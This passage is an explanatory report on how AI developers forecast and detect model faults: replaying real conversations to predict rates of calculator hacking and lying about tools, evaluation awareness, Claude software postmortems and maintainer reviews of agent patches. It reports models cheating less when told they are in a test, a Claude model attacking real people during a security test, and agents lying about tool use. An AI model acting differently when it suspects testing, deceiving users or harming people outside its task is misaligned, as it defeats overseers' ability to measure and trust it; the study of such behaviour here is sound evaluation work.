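For forecasts of the rates themselves, Williams and colleagues mostly use a multiplicative error:

error = the larger of (forecast ÷ observed rate) and (observed rate ÷ forecast)

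The error is the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the observed rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 for the whole study. A count of zero would make the ratio infinite or undefined, so the researchers add half a case to every count.

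The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. The replays gave 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2. The error is

35.2 ÷ 1.7 = 20.7, or about 21-fold.

GPT-5.2 had engaged in calculator hacking 11.0 times per 100,000 replies. The forecast implied that the new model would do this much less often, but the rate rose to 35.2. Assuming no change would have underestimated the new rate by a factor of 3.2.

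Chance in sampling can't explain the forecast's error. In the roughly 200,000 conversations available from GPT-5.2, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means about three cases, while a rate of 35.2 would have produced about 70.

Here are six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast | Error if assuming no change |
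|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 3.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled between the two models, and the replays predicted this increase almost exactly.

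Multiplicative error weights common and rare behaviours equally. The forecast for fabricated facts was wrong by a factor of only 2.5, but it missed 195 cases per 100,000 replies, compared with about 34 for calculator hacking. A company estimating how many users a fault will affect needs the absolute error as well as the multiplicative error.

### The forecast that nothing will change

Before seeing the results, the researchers publicly stated their main hypothesis that the replays would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2. The data didn't support it. The replays did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average (p = 0.66).

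The test scores each forecast by how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were true. For rare behaviours, the penalty compared with a perfect forecast is approximately

f − r + r × ln(r ÷ f),

where f is the forecast and r the observed rate. For calculator hacking, with rates per 100,000, the replay forecast gets a penalty of 73 and the no-change forecast gets 17. Williams and colleagues subtracted one penalty from the other for each behaviour and averaged the differences.

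If neither method were better, each of the 20 differences would be equally likely to favour either one. The test therefore covered every way of reversing the signs of the differences, about a million combinations. The p-value is the share of these combinations that favoured the replays at least as strongly as the real result did, about 66%.

Three behaviours decided the outcome. The no-change forecast did better by 100 points on fabricated facts and by 57 on calculator hacking, while the replays did better by 97 on lying about tools. The other 17 differences nearly cancelled out. The study found no overall advantage for either method, but a result that depends on so few behaviours can't show that the two are equally good.

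Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between the two models. The replay forecast had a smaller multiplicative error than the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and on 3 of the other 9. But the first comparison favours the replays, because it includes only behaviours on which the no-change forecast was wrong by at least 1.5-fold. Nobody knows before a release which behaviours those will be.

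The replays forecast rates better than the Challenging Prompts baseline on 6 of 9 kinds of harmful content (p = 0.047). To convert scores on the hard prompts into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each behaviour to results from only three earlier models. They also corrected an error in this baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirming their hypothesis.

The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. They then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Only the 6 March forecasts would have been available for the release decision, and they didn't significantly beat either baseline (p = 0.64 against no change and 0.13 against Challenging Prompts).

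### Separating two sources of error

A replay can mispredict a new model's behaviour because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the replay software differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. That replay uses the right conversations and the right model, so any difference from the real rate, beyond chance, must come from the software. They call this environment error. Comparing GPT-5.4's replies to its own prefixes with its replies to GPT-5.2's prefixes gives the error from using old conversations.

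Before taking the larger way round, the ratios multiply:

forecast ÷ real rate = (old-prefix replay ÷ own-prefix replay) × (own-prefix replay ÷ real rate)

Suppose a fault occurs 20 times per 100,000 replies with old prefixes, 10 times with the model's own prefixes, and 30 times in real use. The old conversations double the rate and the software divides it by three. These two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is two-thirds of the real rate, off by a factor of only 1.5. A forecast can therefore be close to the real rate even when both of its components are inaccurate.

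For GPT-5.4, the software caused most of the largest errors. Without the errors it caused, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the software accounted for at least an eightfold error in the calculator-hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the programs that generated replies for the replay and for ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference. Calculator hacking also involves a browser, and a replayed web search may not return the same results as the original.

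The rates of many faults varied more from week to week with one model than between successive models, partly because OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent weeks might have been a better choice.

The audit for new faults could be tested on only one case, calculator hacking, which was the only new fault of this kind that the researchers know of in ChatGPT during the period. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit, run afterwards on replays of that release, would have found it in advance. Because this was a single fault and a fairly common one, the result provides little evidence of how well the audit would detect rarer faults.

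### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It can make a test invalid because the input x contains signs of the test, and the model may respond to them. Suppose a model deceives users in 5% of ordinary conversations but in only 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises every test, evaluators will measure 1%, however many tests they run.

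Replayed conversations contain fewer signs of a test because real users wrote the messages. To check this, Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's behaviour to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or from a test. A monitor also read GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will check or grade the model's work.

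| Source of the conversation | Detector answered "test" | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for deception and sabotage | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for exploiting faulty grading | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 29% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The detector's rate was between 98.9% and 100% across all six groups of traditional tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Many of its false alarms on real conversations involved homework or users who were informally testing the model.

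A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while it works. The detector recognised nearly all the AIME problems as tests, but GPT-5.2 seldom reasoned about grading while solving them. The detector also never had to tell replays from real conversations. The similar rates show that replays look no more like tests than real use does, but they don't rule out that a model could learn to tell the two apart by some other sign.

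Newer models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute examines models before their release. In one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. This figure isn't comparable with the detector's 5%, since it is based on the model's own reasoning in one particular test. The Singapore laboratory Neo Research also found test awareness in several Chinese models and gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60%, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

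It is less clear how much awareness changes behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only fell from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

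Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. A model's guess about what the evaluator wants may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test.

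To decide whether to trust a test, a developer needs to measure how evaluation awareness affects the model's behaviour, as well as how often it occurs. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2's awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

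Models can also mistake real situations for tests. During a security test at the AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

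### Replaying agents that use tools

Replaying a chat requires only its text, but replaying a coding agent's work also requires the files, programs and network services that the agent used. The files may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage that the evaluators want to forecast, such as a leak of private data.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's employees, for which they had a full copy of the code. The simulator had four aids:

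- the original session, so that it could return the same result if the new agent made the same request
- the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where it could run commands
- a database of past requests and responses
- read-only access to network services

If the new agent ran a project's tests, for example, the simulator could run them in the container and return the real output.

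To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four aids. A perfect simulation would score 50%. The researchers had improved the simulator and the detector against each other over eight rounds, but a stronger detector might still find differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

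Comparing the simulation's fault rates with known rates is a more useful check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its fault rates were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. The replays also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study doesn't compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's behaviour in use. The evidence that replays can forecast a new model's behaviour is therefore weaker for agents than for chat models.

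### Public conversations for outside auditors

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Participants received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to the release of their conversations with identifying details removed.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models and compared the fault rates with those in real use. The replayed rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

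*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. About 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a fault that affects one reply in a thousand from one that affects one in a million, but not to tell whether a fault has become twice as common.

WildChat is a poor match for current use. About two thirds of the replayed conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for faults connected with tools and long tasks as for other faults. Even so, GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking in the replays at a rate similar to the real one, although the recorded conversations came from models that had never done it.

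Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. In the study of three models, hiding it from the judge raised the average error for dishonesty and similar faults from 2.5 to 3.1. The difference was not statistically significant, but the chain of thought could still matter for faults that depend on intent, because a judge who sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the chain of thought expressed doubt.

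With public data, anyone can replay the same conversations with models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 prompts and 15 models from four companies, and had GPT-5.4 decide whether each reply contained a problem. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll's ranking put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order as Petri's. They suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something about serious misbehaviour, or that Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults. They also caution that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI's models.

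### What recorded conversations leave out

A replay can contain only requests that people have already made. If a new model can run a small business's accounts, people will start to ask for that, but the old conversations contain few such requests. New tools, world events and the school year also change what people ask for. The four models in this study were close relatives with similar features, so the forecasts for them don't show how well the method would work after a large change.

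The replay also stops after one reply. If the new model would give a slightly wrong answer and then defend it for ten messages, the replay includes only the first message. The earlier replies in the prefix come from the old model, so the new model never has to continue from its own. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated more turns, but that was a preliminary experiment on chat, and mistakes may build up more in long agent sessions.

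Language-model judges make mistakes, as the medical benchmarks showed, and checking forecasts after release doesn't reveal all of them, because the same judge grades both the replays and the real conversations. If it misses half the cases of a fault in both, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice the predicted rate. People would have to grade a sample to discover this. The problem could grow if future models write reasoning that is harder to follow, or leave out the steps that reveal their intentions.

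### Harms too rare to appear

Suppose a harm occurs in a share p of conversations, and evaluators replay n of them independently. The probability that none contains the harm is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

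Evaluators who find no cases in 100,000 conversations can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 100,000. With a million conversations, the limit is 3 in a million. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 300 cases a day. These limits assume the judge catches every case, and they double if it catches only half.

A harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Evaluators would need to replay 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce ten cases daily. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none.

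Finding a new kind of fault takes more cases than confirming a known one, because the audit has to detect a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new fault with at least ten cases in the sample. In about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, a fault that occurs in 2.9 of every 100,000 conversations would produce 20 cases on average, and fewer than ten only 0.5% of the time. They found no new fault in those conversations, so a new fault more common than this is unlikely if their assumption holds.

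Evaluators can test for rarer harms by sampling dangerous conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. For example, a harm might occur only in conversations about medicines, which make up 1% of the total. If a million replays of those conversations produce no cases, the upper limit on the harm's rate is 3 in a million for that group and 3 in 100 million for all conversations. This works only if the evaluators know which conversations can lead to the harm, because the calculation misses any cases that occur elsewhere, such as after a question about gardening.

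Deliberately difficult tests are still necessary because replayed conversations may not include the requests that expose a weakness. A model might explain how to make a poison only when someone carefully disguises the request, and perhaps nobody has tried that disguise yet. Red-teamers, people who try to provoke harmful behaviour, can write a thousand such requests in advance. If the model complies with even one, the developer has found a weakness that could matter even if people rarely exploit it. These tests can also cover abilities that the old model lacked and its conversations therefore couldn't test.

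Hard tests are a poor guide to how often a fault will occur. GPT-5.4 passed all of OpenAI's hard prompts about non-violent crime, and the researchers' formula used that result to predict 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. Replaying real conversations predicted 12.0, and the observed rate was 11.4. Users had evidently found ways to get help with such crimes that the hard prompts didn't cover.

Material from each kind of test can be used in the other. After incidents with an agent that worked for long periods, OpenAI turned the observed failures into adversarial tests. It found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists Deployment Simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

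## Faults in Claude's software that reviews and tests missed

The software around a model can make its answers worse even when the model stays the same. This happened to Anthropic's Claude in August and September 2025, and again in March and April 2026. Both times, users complained for weeks before Anthropic found all the causes. There were six in all, each a separate change to the software. Anthropic then published detailed accounts of what each change did and why its checks had missed the problem.

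### Wrong servers, stray characters and a compiler fault

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers the 2025 faults. On 5 August, Anthropic's software began mistakenly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. This initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were spread across servers accidentally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

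People whose requests went to these servers got worse answers. Some got them repeatedly, because later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as earlier ones. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Others noticed nothing, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Engineers released a corrected version on 4 September.

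On 25 August, engineers misconfigured the servers that use Google's TPU chips. An optimisation meant to save time then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got an answer with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The engineers identified the cause and undid the change on 2 September.

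The third fault was in a compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. Before Claude's software draws a token, it keeps only the most likely ones, up to a combined probability of 0.99 or 0.999. Fully sorting the candidates takes time because the model is spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which finds the most likely tokens quickly but may make mistakes about the least likely ones. The compiler fault sometimes caused this shortcut to drop the most likely token.

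Suppose the model is writing a line of code and gives a closing bracket a probability of 98%. If the software drops the bracket, it has to choose from the tokens that share the other 2%, nearly all of which would break the program. This fault therefore did the most damage when the most likely token had a very high probability. By contrast, ordinary rounding differences, as in the thousand answers about Feynman, swap two tokens that were almost equally likely.

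The compiler fault had existed for some time. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. They later found the cause: some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so different steps could rank different tokens highest. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding the compiler fault in the shortcut.

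The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. Its engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as well. They also replaced the approximate method with an exact one that was slightly slower.

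### Why it took weeks

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, then releases it to a small "canary" group of users first. The complaints that began in early August looked like the usual variation in feedback, and engineers did not investigate until late August. When complaints jumped on August 29, the engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's routine change.

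Anthropic concedes that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that checks only the final result may still record a success. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Finally, three faults were active at once, on different platforms and at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to any single cause.

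A fault like the misrouting is very hard to find from averages. Suppose the right servers handle 80% of requests well and the wrong ones 60%. The table shows how many requests engineers would have to grade in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, calculated with the method in the section on coding agents.

| Comparison | Difference | Requests per group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic before and after, with 0.8% misrouted | 0.16 points | about 980,000 |
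| All traffic before and after, with 16% misrouted | 3.2 points | about 2,600 |
| Requests on the wrong servers and on the right ones | 20 points | about 80 |

An engineer can find the fault with 160 graded requests by comparing the two groups of servers directly, but needs almost two million when looking only at the overall average in early August. Running the evaluation on separate test servers won't reveal the fault with any number of requests, because those servers don't have the routing error.

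Faults that make requests fail are far easier to catch than faults that make answers worse. On 16 June 2026, requests to several Claude models began to fail at 17:23 UTC, and the error rate reached about 10%. Anthropic posted a public notice at 17:29, according to its incident page, *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). A program can count failed requests within seconds because each one produces an error. The server returns a poor answer in the same way as a good one, so somebody has to grade it before anyone can count it.

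### Three changes to Claude Code

The faults of spring 2026 were in Claude Code's harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that were made on different dates and affected different groups of users, but together looked like a general decline.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default setting for how much the models reason before they act, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results much faster for most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April Anthropic restored it to high. The change was deliberate and the tests had shown the loss in quality, but Anthropic had misjudged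 how much users would mind.

The second change, on 26 March, did contain a bug. Claude Code keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later refer to why it edited a file or ran a command. Anthropic's servers also keep a processed copy of a recent conversation, which makes the next message cheaper. After an hour without activity, that copy is gone and the servers must process the whole conversation again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave an extreme case in which a user returns to a conversation of 900,000 tokens and the first message would use a significant part of their allowance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*.

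To reduce this cost, engineers made Claude Code delete old reasoning when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. It was supposed to do this once, but it deleted everything except the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept editing with less and less record of why it had started, and users found it forgetful, repetitive and odd in its choice of tools. The deletions also stopped the servers from reusing their processed copies, which probably explains why some users ran out of their allowance early.

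This bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

Anthropic calls a session left idle for an hour a corner case, but the programmer Simon Willison routinely worked in such sessions. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open, after recently closing dozens more, and estimated spending more time in old sessions than in new ones. One heavy user's habits don't show how common this was. But if the bug lowered success in old sessions from 80% to 60%, a person who did half their work in them would see their average success rate fall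 by 10 percentage points, while a test set of only fresh sessions would show no drop.

The third change added one line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so the line limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic released the line with the new model on 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. While investigating users' complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did (ablation) and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

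A 3% drop is close to what noise can produce. If this evaluation were as noisy as the coding tests described earlier, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between sweeps, two single sweeps of an unchanged system would show a drop of 3 points or more about 8% of the time. Engineers who try many prompt lines on many evaluations should expect a few such drops by chance. The result is more believable because it appeared in two models. About four sweeps of each version would be enough to detect a real 3-point drop reliably, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs or a margin of error. Withdrawing the line was still sensible, since shorter replies were worth little if the code got worse.

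One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first towards editing it first, with less reasoning. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in this audit but that the symptoms match. Laurenzo worked from records of what the agent did and didn't need to know what had changed in the software.

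Another user claimed that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. But the phrases this user complained about, such as "short and concise", differ from the line Anthropic says it removed, so they may belong to other instructions.

### What reading the code can establish

The line about reply length was clear and matched what its writers wanted, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with it. Whether it made the model worse at programming depended on the model's weights, and the only practical way to find out was to run the model with and without the line.

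The same prompt text can also improve one model's output and worsen another's. In a public conversation in July 2026, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team described cutting the system prompt by 80% for Anthropic's newest models (Willison, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, 2026). Earlier models needed many examples, but newer ones did better without them because their own ideas were more creative. The older models still get the full prompt. Shihipar said it took many evaluations to work this out.

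Other faults depended on conditions that don't appear in the code under review. The load-balancing change of 29 August did damage only because some requests were already going to the wrong servers. The code for selecting the most likely tokens was correct as written, and a reviewer would rightly have approved it, but the compiler changed what it did at some batch sizes.

The caching bug is the best counterexample, because a careful enough reader could have found it. After the incident, Anthropic reran its automated review tool on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code repositories, and Opus 4.6 didn't. The bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code, the API and the reasoning feature, so a reviewer who saw only one repository lacked relevant information. More capable reviewers with more context will find more bugs of this kind.

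It is hard to judge how much more from one bug. Anthropic already knew that this change was faulty, and it doesn't say how many attempts each model had or how often Opus 4.7 raises false alarms on sound changes. When the company began using its review tool on nearly every change, the share of changes that received substantial comments rose from 16% to 54%, according to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. That would be a large gain for any software company, though about two thirds of those bugs would still have got through. The share caught will probably rise as models improve.

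A reviewer who found every bug would see that the caching change makes Claude Code delete the model's reasoning on every turn once a session has been idle for an hour, and would reject it. But the reviewer still couldn't say how much worse the answers would be, because the overall loss is the share of work done in such sessions multiplied by the fall in quality there, and both numbers have to come from observation. Even after the bug is fixed, no one can tell from the code whether the agent succeeds on 60% of tasks or 90%.

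Anthropic's evaluations also missed these faults, but for reasons that engineers can correct. They can add idle sessions to the test set, run it on the servers that customers use, include more kinds of task, and repeat it often enough to reduce the noise. No similar change to code review would let a reviewer determine a program's success rate by reading its code.

Code inspection is better than testing at establishing what a system can never do. By reading the software of the online shop's refund assistant, engineers can confirm that it opens only the records of the customer who has logged in, that card numbers never enter the model's input, and that any refund above $200 waits for a member of staff. These limits hold whatever the model writes, because ordinary code enforces them. In testing, 10,000 runs without a breach would still be compatible with a breach rate of 3 in 10,000. Inspection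 can also find a rare defect that an average would hide, such as the original routing error.

Even these guarantees assume that the compiler and chips carry out the code as written, so engineers should test the compiler and chips too. The shop could not learn from any of this reading that its assistant gets only 40% of disputed deliveries right.

### Reading code that a model wrote

When a coding agent edits a program, the edit is an output, y in the formula for expected quality. A person who reads the edit and judges whether it is good is a grader. This differs from reading the agent's own software, and it can measure quality directly if the person reads enough edits.

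It can also correct a cheaper grader. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified accept a code edit, or patch, if it passes automated tests. Maintainers of real projects also want code that fits the project's conventions and that others can understand. METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, has twice studied how much the two standards differ.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent never saw the developers' tests, and its work passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge into the project without changes.

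| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from problems with the main functionality, patches that passed had nearly as many problems as those that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts text only between visible characters, so that it never splits an emoji. The agent's version counts the breaks between characters, adds one, and checks whether the total is zero. A reader can see that the total is never zero and the check is useless, but no test will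 fail because of it.

With only four passing patches, the result is imprecise. If half of all such patches were good enough to merge, METR would still have had a 6% chance of finding that none of the four were. METR's staff also weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a stronger study. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches from agents, 265 of which had passed the tests. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They didn't know which patches came from agents.

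The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests, and about half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

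The adjustment makes two assumptions that favour different sides. It treats 68% as exact, although with 47 patches the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 55% to 81%. This would put the example's adjusted score between 42% and 62%. It also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad ones, the correction used earlier for faulty judges would give

(0.34 − 0.10) ÷ (0.68 − 0.10) = 0.41,

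so the model's true score would be 41% instead of 50%.

Maintainers rejected many patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. But some that had passed the tests didn't fix the reported problem, and others broke something else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

METR does not conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The conditions also differed from real reviewing. The maintainers couldn't run a project's automated checks, but METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which made their reviews more lenient in that respect.

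Automated tests can also be too strict. Developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out. METR found this problem in only 1 of the 27 issues it examined, but those issues came from a benchmark that people had already screened for it.

Newer agents still struggle to meet maintainers' standards on hard tasks. FrontierCode, a benchmark that the company Cognition released in June 2026, measures whether maintainers would merge an agent's work. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the benchmark's hardest tasks, 13.4%, according to *FrontierCode* (2026), a summary by the software vendor Hyrax. Because this score covers only the hardest tasks, it can't show whether agents have improved since METR's study.

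### Evaluation on live systems

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised evaluations that could more reliably tell working software from broken software, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release and began building better tools for investigating complaints without exposing private conversations.

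The events of spring 2026 are a partial test of these measures. Anthropic says it immediately confirmed that its servers and programming interface were working properly, which suggests that it could now check them more quickly. But all three changes affected the software above that level. An evaluation that sends requests straight to the model's interface doesn't use Claude Code's prompt, default effort or handling of old sessions, so a production evaluation has to go through the same product that users do.

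In 2026 Anthropic added measures for that level:

- More of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code instead of a test version.
- Every change to the system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, with further ablations of individual lines.
- Its review tool would receive the additional repositories that had helped Opus 4.7 find the caching bug.
- Any change that might make answers worse would have a soak period, in which it runs for a while before wider release, and would then reach users gradually.

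A soak period has to be long enough for the fault to appear. The caching bug began only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a trial shorter than that couldn't have included any affected sessions, however many people took part.

Gradual release also gives engineers a fair comparison if they choose the first users at random. Suppose Claude Code succeeds in 80% of sessions and a new prompt line lowers this to 77%. Engineers would need about 2,900 graded sessions with the line and 2,900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Both groups use the product in the same week, so engineers can't mistake a change in users' requests for a change in quality.

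Real sessions have no answer key, so that comparison needs a grader. Anthropic internally uses a Claude model, which counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without correction. Anthropic reports that success on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. It warns that shifts in workload can move the rate in the short term. Such a steep rise could also hide a temporary fault, which is another reason to compare two groups at the same time rather than one month with the next.

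Anthropic also relies on users to report problems, and their reports led it to the faults in both incidents. This works less well when nobody is checking the output. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ points out that a programmer notices poor work and corrects it, while in an automated pipeline the mistake may surface only several tasks later. Companies that run agents unattended need to grade a sample of the results themselves.

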